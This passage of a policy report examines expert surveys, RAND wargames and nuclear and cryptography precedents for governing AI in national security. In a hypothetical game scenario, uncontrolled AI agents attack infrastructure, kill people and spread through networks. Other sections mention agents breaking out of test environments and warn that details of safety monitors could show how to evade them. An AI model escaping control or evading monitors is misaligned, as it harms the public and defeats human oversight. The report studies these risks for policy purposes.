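On the speed of AI development versus safety, 38 per cent of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. The gap between the last two groups is only about three people, but 12 per cent of respondents would strongly prioritise safety, compared with 2 per cent for speed.

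Hegseth's instruction to put speed ahead of alignment therefore had few wholehearted supporters among the people IST asked. But his instruction was about how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, while IST asked how fast people should develop it, so a respondent could easily want slower development and faster military adoption.

When survey respondents named the biggest gaps in American defences against AI threats, 59 per cent chose the speed of response, ahead of legal and regulatory frameworks (48 per cent) and coordination between government and companies (38 per cent). In written answers, about a quarter of those who discussed obstacles to military AI blamed slow, outdated purchasing. Yet only 10 per cent of respondents wanted developers to give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. The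 other three combinations of purpose and autonomy each drew between 22 and 28 per cent.

In their written answers, respondents also complained that the government can't test AI systems for itself and has to trust companies' claims. Several worried that firms would use this dependence to shape policy in their own interest. They preferred information sharing between companies and government to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, because such a project would tie the state even more closely to a few firms. Others said that military data is held in separate systems under classification rules, where AI tools can't easily use it. Secrecy can therefore slow the adoption of AI, which agencies also want.

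### The 61 per cent

IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), opened by reporting that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61 per cent, based on answers to two questions.

One question asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The other asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Respondents answered both by choosing a range. Only 56 of the 111 gave a concrete answer to each:

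| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Thirty-four people put the risk at or above their limit, which is 61 per cent of the 56 who answered both questions but 31 per cent of the whole sample. Answers from the other 55 could have moved the result a long way in either direction. Only 45 per cent of the 56 put the risk above their limit, although a heading in the full report describes most experts as doing so. The nine people in the middle row might be on either side of their own limit, because each range covers several values.

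The 61 per cent figure also does not show that respondents wanted to slow down. They estimated the risk of a catastrophe from anybody's AI, including a terrorist's or China's, but the limit they set was on the risk they would accept in pursuing leadership. A respondent who mainly fears a Chinese system could estimate a risk far above that limit and conclude that the United States should go faster.

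Most respondents named a limit on acceptable risk, which official strategies and open letters don't give. About 35 per cent would accept only a risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent, while 26 per cent would accept 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept 20 per cent or more. Another 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure. Officials who agree that a risk must be "acceptable" may therefore differ by a factor of 20 about how much risk that allows.

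Their answers on loss of control look more alarming. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. But only 26 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 10 per cent or higher. Many of them must think that AI could escape control without killing millions of people. Some may have counted small incidents, such as an agent briefly breaking out of a test environment, whereas safety researchers usually mean something much harder to reverse.

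### Wanting agreements and doubting that they work

The most puzzling results concern international rules. Respondents rated several diplomatic and geopolitical risks from one to five, and the lack of international norms for military AI scored highest. More than a third gave it a five. Nobody gave any other risk a five, which is odd in a group this size and may reflect a quirk in the question. About 61 per cent also wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, while 10 per cent were opposed and 17 per cent uncertain. Yet respondents rated international coordination lowest among the remedies for catastrophic AI risk.

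Testing and evaluation came first, with 74 per cent rating it four or five out of five for effectiveness, followed by technical safeguards at 69 per cent. These figures come from the report's numbered findings, while its summary gives 79 and 74 per cent. Only the summary has a percentage for international coordination, 44, which is best treated as approximate. The 61 per cent for arms control also appears only in the summary, but it is consistent with the findings' figures for the other answers.

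Part of the explanation is that the questions had different subjects. The question about remedies covered catastrophic risks in general. A treaty on AI-enabled weapons might keep two armies from handing decisions to machines, but it would not address an accident in an American laboratory or a criminal with a downloaded model.

People can also want an agreement without expecting to get one. Fourteen respondents answered "Other" on arms control, and most gave qualified support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such a treaty, and others thought non-binding norms should come first. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but questioned whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

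Coordination ranked last, but opinions on it were more spread out than on any other remedy, with sizeable groups at every point on the scale, so the ranking does not amount to a rejection.

The 42 people who chose to answer IST's section on nuclear weapons, most of them defence or weapons specialists, gave more definite answers. Asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72 per cent backed confidence-building measures, steps such as exchanges of information that make rivals less likely to misread each other. In the same group, 62 per cent supported bans on particular uses and 59 per cent wanted AI to help verify treaties, while only 26 per cent favoured relying on informal norms alone. The support for verification fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare.

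The practitioners' ranking of remedies has a weakness. The threat they named most often was misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72 per cent placed in their top three. Testing American models can make those models harder to misuse, but it has no effect on models that rivals build themselves. The remaining options are defence, deterrence or some kind of agreement. The respondents were not confident about defence. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity section, 57 per cent expected AI to favour attackers, as did 13 of the 25 who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. People who expect defenders to lose ground therefore have more reason than most to want coordination to work.

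Despite their doubts, most still want rules. In the cybersecurity group, 93 per cent wanted some regulatory standard for AI-related cyber risks, and 85 per cent wanted oversight in place before AI systems could match expert attackers. The group split almost evenly over whether the rules should come from the federal government, from each industry's regulator or from both. Among all the survey's respondents, 96 per cent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

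### How AI experts answer a similar question

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

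Saeri and colleagues, like IST, asked people to choose three leading AI threats, but they asked about harm in general over five years, whereas IST asked about threats to American national security.

| Place | IST: national security practitioners | Saeri and colleagues: AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse by adversaries, 72% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 27% |
| 2 | Automated disinformation, 51% | Concentration of power, 24% |
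| 3 | Security flaws in AI systems, 39% | Disinformation and influence, 22% |
| Next | People gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% (tied for third) | Loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities, 22% each |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the AI experts had 24 narrow categories and their votes were bound to be spread out. The rankings are more informative. Both groups ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon first and disinformation high, which supports the view that security agencies and researchers largely agree about misuse. The clearest difference is the experts' concern that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. A question about threats to the United States is less likely to draw that answer, especially if the people gaining power are American.

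Both surveys also asked about catastrophes, but the answers can't be compared because the definitions differed. Saeri and colleagues counted anything that killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did similar damage to institutions by 2030, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. IST counted only events that killed more than 10 million people.

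The experts saw a 17 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 7 per cent chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. If they are right, the danger of this competition depends a good deal on how developers and states conduct it. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The researchers also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

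These experts were not a sample of AI safety researchers. They included policy advisers, risk managers and technologists, and they rated the likelihood of harm only in fields they knew. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is also the first author of the IST survey, so the two communities overlap even here. Opinion among AI researchers in general is different again. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them, and the existential threat was not their main concern, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

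These surveys also don't show what Chinese officials think, which matters as much for any agreement as what American officials think. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking AI experts in both countries which risks they fear and which remedies look most promising. The paper predicts many contradictory answers at first, but also some unexpected common ground.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave most of the responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public most exposed to harm. Sharing responsibility this way can go wrong in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which industry participants kept waiting for officials to use powerful AI tools decisively. The officials replied that they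 didn't trust the tools and that industry had the expertise.

### A cyberattack with no known author

Exercises require participants to choose a course of action, which few survey questions do. RAND runs the largest known series of exercises about advanced AI. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of games. Rich Girven had earlier counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

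A game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group, and note-takers record what the players want to know and do. Halfway through, the situation changes, usually for the worse.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games from 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current and former officials.

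In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. All four groups tried to work out whether China was behind it, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread.

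RAND's players didn't put numbers on this choice, but a simple calculation shows why they might disagree even with identical intelligence. Suppose the culprit is either China or a rogue AI, and let *q* be the probability that it is the AI. Confronting China by mistake would do harm *A*, and cooperating with China when it was the attacker would do harm *B*. Cooperation is the better bet when

*q* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *B*, which rearranges to *q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

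A player who thinks a mistaken confrontation would be three times as harmful as misplaced trust should cooperate once *q* passes 25 per cent, while one who thinks the reverse should wait until it passes 75 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, they will give the president opposite advice. Better attribution would bring them to agree only if it moved *q* below 25 or above 75 per cent.

Attribution was one of the capabilities players most wanted. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A government that can't see what is happening may therefore be more dangerous to its rivals as well as more vulnerable. Safety researchers could accept this as an argument for early visibility.

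In the second half, set a week later, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through the world's networks and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives. All four groups now said international cooperation was vital, specifically including with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up and used beforehand. They also considered ways to fight back, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many doubted that any response would work once the agents had spread so far.

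Players repeatedly found limits to what government knew and could do. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines and utilities, but didn't know which those were or whether anyone could switch them off separately. They wanted to capture and study copies of the AI, but most people with the skills to do so work for private companies. Some preparations, such as stronger defences for military communications and critical infrastructure, would help no matter who was to blame.

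### A race with a deadline

Another RAND scenario bears more directly on the dispute over speed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks for government support.

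The players split much as the national security and AI safety communities do. Those who thought falling behind China was a bigger danger than any threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

Players who expected AGI to bring a decisive first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were prepared to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also gave more weight to options that would help American AI development but could unsettle relations with China in a crisis. Fearon's doubts about AI that could disarm a rival would lead us to expect this pattern.

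Neither the Chinese timetable nor the American company's claim came with proof. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and judge whether a lead would last. Respondents to IST's survey similarly complained that officials depend on vendors to tell them what AI can do. If the government can't check these claims itself, a company that wants public money has a reason to announce a breakthrough early, and officials who fear China have a reason to believe it.

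In IST's survey, 38 per cent of respondents chose "balanced", but players in the game had to tell the president whether to back the company, counter China or open talks. The game shows that a preference for balance does little to settle that choice under a deadline. Predd and colleagues found that players often called for more investment and looser energy rules, which are both ways to go faster. The players were not IST's respondents, so the results can't show whether the same people would abandon the middle ground under pressure.

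### What a game cannot show

RAND's games are good at raising questions that planners have overlooked, but they are much weaker as predictions. Smith and colleagues use them to explore problems whose structure nobody understands yet, and hope to look for trends only after many more runs. Agreement among four groups is suggestive, but the same organisation wrote the scenario, prepared the options for players to discuss and decided what to record.

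The largest gap in both scenarios is that nobody plays China. In the second half of Robot Insurgency, the players call for Chinese help, but no Chinese official can refuse it, ask for concessions or accuse the Americans of building the rogue agents. The players are also told for certain that AI agents are to blame. A real president would have an intelligence assessment that might be wrong, and Beijing would have no particular reason to believe it.

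Some games do include a rival. In Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, players represent states such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. Such a game can show how an agreement breaks down when both sides have choices. But an American or British expert playing China still acts on their own idea of what China would do.

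Governments outside the United States have begun to use similar exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Each exercise put 15 to 20 officials in the role of cabinet members facing an AI-related crisis. RAND Europe, a security organisation, designed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, using evidence from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a day-long scenario exercise with the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the worst scenarios immediately, but calls its findings preliminary.

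### Where answers and play diverge

Some survey findings match results from the games. The 25 people who answered IST's section on chemical and biological weapons chose surveillance and early warning of disease more often than any other use of AI against those threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which followed RAND's games on a biological scenario, also lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities the government should consider. IST's respondents named slow response as the main gap in American defences, and the players in Robot Insurgency kept asking for plans that didn't exist.

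Testing, a preventive measure, was the survey's top remedy, but the players in Robot Insurgency asked mostly for attribution, shutdown switches, backup systems and secure communications. Much of this difference comes from the game's format, since play begins after prevention has failed. RAND chose that starting point because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. The players' requests therefore indicate what governments need in an emergency, and they don't show that testing is less valuable than the survey's respondents thought.

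The survey and the game differ most over cooperation with China. IST's respondents rated international coordination the least effective remedy, while all four groups of players called it vital, including the one made up entirely of current and former officials. Most of the difference is probably due to the change of opponent. When respondents think about AI risk in general, China is a likely source of the threat, and 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries. In the second half of the game, both countries face the same attacker, and neither gains if the other's power stations fail.

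Some players wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before the crisis. Officials would have to build it during ordinary rivalry, when they rate coordination lowest, and the game did not test whether China would answer.

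## Historical precedents: nuclear weapons, safety technology and cryptography

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Writers on AI governance often discuss that failure. They have paid less attention to American efforts to make rivals' nuclear weapons safer and to the NSA's long campaign to keep strong encryption from the public.

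### Atomic energy, 1945–46

Scientists were the first to want secrecy about nuclear fission. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues, with limited success, to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard and six other scientists at the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory told the government that secrecy could not protect the country for long.

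In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) pointed out that British, French and Russian physicists already knew the basic facts. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Buying up the world's uranium wouldn't help, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger arsenal wouldn't help either, because an enemy that feared being outgunned might strike first. They wanted an international agreement instead, and suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan, to protect the trust an agreement would need.

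The Franck Report favoured openness only if there was hope of an international agreement. Otherwise, it argued, the government should hide the bomb for as long as possible, because rivals who were only guessing that it worked would join the arms race reluctantly. The report itself was secret, and military censors inked out parts of it.

After Hiroshima the argument became public. *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945), in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that 515 scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called for international control. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, first tested a bomb in August 1949, about when Franck and his colleagues had expected a rival to catch up. The spies' success supports the scientists' forecast that secrecy would fail, but it also suggests that the secrets had some value, since Soviet physicists might have needed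 longer without them.

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American position on international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the committee's consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their difficulty was that making fuel for a power station begins with the same steps as making explosive for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have had to judge what its owner intended.

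*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or firmly control the world's uranium and thorium, run all plants producing fissile material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still do other research and operate the safer kinds of reactor under licence. Any national plant for producing fissile material would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

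A government that still wanted a bomb would have to seize one of the Authority's plants, which other countries would easily notice. The consultants thought it would then need about a year to build enough weapons to pose a significant threat, giving other countries time to respond. The consultants proposed no punishments, and enforcement would rely on what Los Alamos National Laboratory calls "transparency and cooperative security measures".

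*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the United States disclose what it knew about atomic energy in stages. Negotiators would get enough theory to understand the problem. The international Authority would get practical knowledge as it took over each activity, and it could leave weapons research until late. American plants would stay on American soil during the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed. The report accepts that the American monopoly would fade within five to twenty years anyway, so the United States would be giving up a temporary advantage.

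The consultants hadn't wanted to write about stages because they feared that a schedule would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger, because the United States had sent its armies home while the Soviet Union had kept its own.

### What Baruch changed, and why nobody went first

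President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his mid-seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how he altered it. Baruch thought a warning of three months to a year was too short. He wanted guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, which the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, which they thought unworkable.

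The United States had itself defended the veto a year earlier, because it would not let others send its forces to war. Removing the veto for atomic violations, as Baruch proposed, would probably have added little security. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war with or without a vote, and the UN Charter already allowed countries to defend one another against an armed attack. Baruch's side could partly answer this by pointing out that a country might seize a plant long before it attacked anybody. The American delegation suggested widening the definition of "armed attack" to cover such preparations, which might have achieved much of what Baruch wanted without a fight over the veto.

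Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on June 19, five days after Baruch's speech. His proposal, the United Nations document *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), called on countries to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Countries would also pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Committees would work out the controls. Gromyko kept the veto, and Soviet negotiators later offered only periodic inspections of declared sites.

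Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order of events:

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty, then an international survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium | A ban, and destruction of all bombs within three months |
| Later | The Authority takes over plants; the United States gives up its bombs at a stage to be agreed | Committees recommend methods of control |
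| If the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union has opened its territory, and the United States still has bombs | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union has accepted no working controls |

Two honest governments could have reached the same deadlock, because whoever moved first had to trust the other to finish. Moving in stages reduces this risk when each side can hand over what it has in small portions, such as surveys and scientific papers. But at some point the United States would go from having a usable arsenal to having none, and American officials never said when. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. The American law of July 1946 barred exchanges of industrial atomic information until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards, which may have made the promise to share look less sincere.

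In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In Wu's account, the Americans did not explore an opening in 1947, when the Soviets suggested that the control body might decide by majority "in appropriate cases" and nobody pressed them on which cases. The talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

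A gentler version of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Distrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, so it benefited from delay.

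Advocates of international rules can still cite this episode, because officials in the only country with the bomb seriously considered handing it over. The episode gives less support to the usual compromise, in which the leading country keeps its advantage until all the others have proved trustworthy. That arrangement looks much like permanent inferiority to the country that has to open up first.

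### Locks on a rival's weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Allied aircraft and missiles there carried American warheads, sometimes with only a few American guards, and American officials feared that an officer, an ally or a thief might use a warhead without permission.

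A Soviet nuclear weapon in the wrong hands could also start a war, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use coded locks too, even though the two countries had just come close to fighting over Cuba. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it. American officials kept the engineering secret because details of how the lock fitted into a warhead could have revealed the warhead's design or a way round the lock. In 1971 the two governments promised each other to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, but neither had to show the other how. Soviet weapons did get coded locks, though it's hard to establish how much they owed to American hints.

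The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to study when a state will help a rival with safety technology. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, he found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. A government can pass on a simple safety idea in a speech, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

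Sharing safety technology also requires fear of a rival's accidents, but that fear alone can't explain which countries Washington helped, since it had reason to fear an unauthorised launch from Russia, China or Pakistan. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material. In the same decade Washington declined to give China permissive action links (PALs), which lock weapons against unauthorised use, and contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke down amid accusations of Chinese espionage. The receiving state also has to trust the giver. After 2001 Pakistan accepted American help with nuclear security but was wary of American locks, because its officials feared a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

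Applied to AI, Ding's conditions sort safety methods roughly as follows. The entries are judgements, not findings of his:

| Safety method | What a short description conveys | What closer help would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and emergency contacts | Nearly everything | Little, if the reports leave out working exploits |
| Rules for halting a training run | Most of it | How advanced the developer's systems are |
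| Monitors that watch for bad behaviour | The principle | How to evade the monitors |
| Detectors that read a model's internal activity | The principle | Access to the model's weights |
| Training that makes a model follow instructions | Some of it | Techniques that make the model more useful |

A Chinese laboratory could read about OpenAI's 30-minute rule for halting a run in a newspaper and copy it, but it could not learn to build reliable deception detectors that way. The Americans best able to teach it would have to demonstrate the detectors on real models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches the same practical conclusion from permissive action links (PALs). It advises the United States to avoid technical matters, where help with safety might also advance Chinese capabilities, and to concentrate on risk management and incident reporting.

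The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. A PAL does not make a weapon more powerful, whereas a model that does what its operators ask is both a better product and a better weapon. Even a PAL is not quite neutral, because a government that trusts its PALs may be more willing to disperse its weapons and keep them ready to fire. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their race model.

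The trust that Ding's account requires is scarce now. The United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Experts from the two countries met there for unofficial talks in July 2026. By then, rivalry had "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers and co-hosted the meeting. Such talks can keep experts acquainted, which RAND considers critical for later cooperation, but they can't authorise the experts to share anything secret.

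### The campaign against public cryptography

If foreigners had used good codes, the NSA's eavesdropping would have been much harder. Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious work on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical system built on similar ideas. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found much the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but this delayed public knowledge of the methods by only about four years.

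The first attempts to control cryptography targeted research. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the main engineering society to warn that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break the law on arms exports. Hellman presented his group's papers anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one of them from a university researcher, and withdrew both orders after protests. Government lawyers also doubted that the arms-export rules could constitutionally stop scientists from publishing. In the early 1980s the NSA then persuaded some researchers to submit papers for voluntary review, but it had no power to stop the others from publishing.

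One episode from those years is good evidence of the agency's expertise. When the government adopted a standard cipher in 1977, critics suspected the NSA of weakening it, and its 56-bit key was indeed short. But IBM, which designed the cipher, had also protected it against a powerful attack then unknown to outsiders. The NSA knew of the attack and asked IBM to keep it secret. Academic researchers discovered it independently more than ten years later. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the design hid an improvement or a weakness. Customers are in much the same position when a developer changes an AI model after a classified test.

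By the 1990s the dispute had moved to products. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try:

- A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A computer testing a million a second would get through them in 13 days.
- A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and the same computer would need about 2,300 years.

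Both the weaker keys and the longer ones soon stopped offering much protection. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephone users strong encryption while the government held a spare copy of each key. Few people wanted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to use the encryption while defeating the spare-key feature. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had also spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Some courts held that program code was protected speech, software companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed encryption that worked. In 2000 the government lifted most of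 its restrictions on exporting encryption.

The controls partly worked. They kept weak encryption in common use for years, which presumably helped the NSA read a good deal of traffic. But opponents of the controls prevailed because they could publish a method in a journal or copy a program at no cost, and had support from customers and courts. The restrictions also did damage at home long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many modern browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade keys, which some software still supported.

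### How far the lessons carry

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences that critics point out, but thinks the comparison is still useful. A precedent can supply useful concepts, warn against a mistake or make a bold proposal respectable, even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. This is fair, but a warning applies to AI only if the cause of the earlier failure is present again, so each lesson must be tested separately.

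Truman could offer to hand over nuclear plants and bombs because the American state owned them. Today companies build the leading AI models, so a president who wanted to make a similar offer would first have to take control of the models or win the companies' consent. In this respect AI is closer to encryption, where firms that wanted to satisfy their customers became the National Security Agency's strongest opponents. But companies may favor secrecy when it protects their products.

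Nuclear power, where governments regulate the companies that run plants, is also a better guide here than nuclear weapons. Of the 43 works in Hatz's review, those that draw on nuclear power are the most optimistic. They borrow measures that a country can adopt without a rival's agreement: the kind of risk threshold that Khlaaf and West want for military AI, duties to report accidents and near-misses, and laws that make operators pay for damage.

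Someone who steals a model's weights can start using them almost at once, whereas someone who stole a bomb design still faced years of mining and building. The encryption disputes are therefore the closer precedent for finished models and published ideas, and they suggest that controls will delay the spread but seldom do much more. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He warns that a developer counting on a secret lead to do its safety research at the end would therefore have very little time for it.

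Like AI, atomic energy had both civilian and military uses, so the consultants of 1946 proposed putting every dangerous activity under one international owner. They could propose this because almost no civilian nuclear industry existed yet. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology used worldwide, so an authority with the same powers would own a large part of the economy. The consultants' distinction between dangerous and ordinary activities may still be useful. For example, an agreement could cover only the largest training runs and leave everything else to national law.

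Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because few companies can make them and frontier developers need so many. Mauricio Baker, in a work covered by Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. The parallel is imperfect because chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble detecting hidden ones, and because counting chips does nothing about a model that somebody has already released.

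Some differences from the nuclear case may make AI easier to govern. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 1946 had more sharply opposed interests than those of today, and knew less about each other. But everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas AI has had no comparable disaster, and many of its accident risks still sound theoretical to officials. The shock of the bomb also made governments willing to discuss radical plans only for a brief period, roughly 1944 to 1951. Lilienthal's consultants had about two months to draft theirs, which is a good reason to work out the details of an AI agreement before a crisis creates a demand for one.

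Any agreement about chips would face the Baruch Plan's central problem. The United States and its allies control much of the supply, so a scheme that counted everyone's chips but left that control in place could look to China much as Baruch's proposal looked to the Soviet Union. "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz reviews, tries to meet this objection by offering a broad share of frontier AI's benefits to countries that regulate it, while members restrict supplies to countries that stay out. That may well attract smaller countries, but a rival that expects to make its own advanced chips within a few years has less reason to join, just as the Soviet Union had little reason to accept controls on a weapon it was about to build.

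## The American government's access to models before release

Companies own the leading AI models, so American officials can examine one before its release only if the company consents or a law compels it to. Since 2024 officials have mostly relied on consent. In June 2026 they used compulsion for 18 days, and by December they had reportedly held back several models without telling the public.

### Voluntary agreements, and a model that Anthropic would not release

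In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

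Government interest grew sharply after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's researchers worried more about how the model used software flaws than about its skill at finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that it could turn flaws into "exploit primitives" and combine these into a complete attack. A primitive is a small, dependable capability, such as reading a part of a computer's memory that should be off limits. One primitive rarely gives an attacker control of a machine, but a chain of them can.

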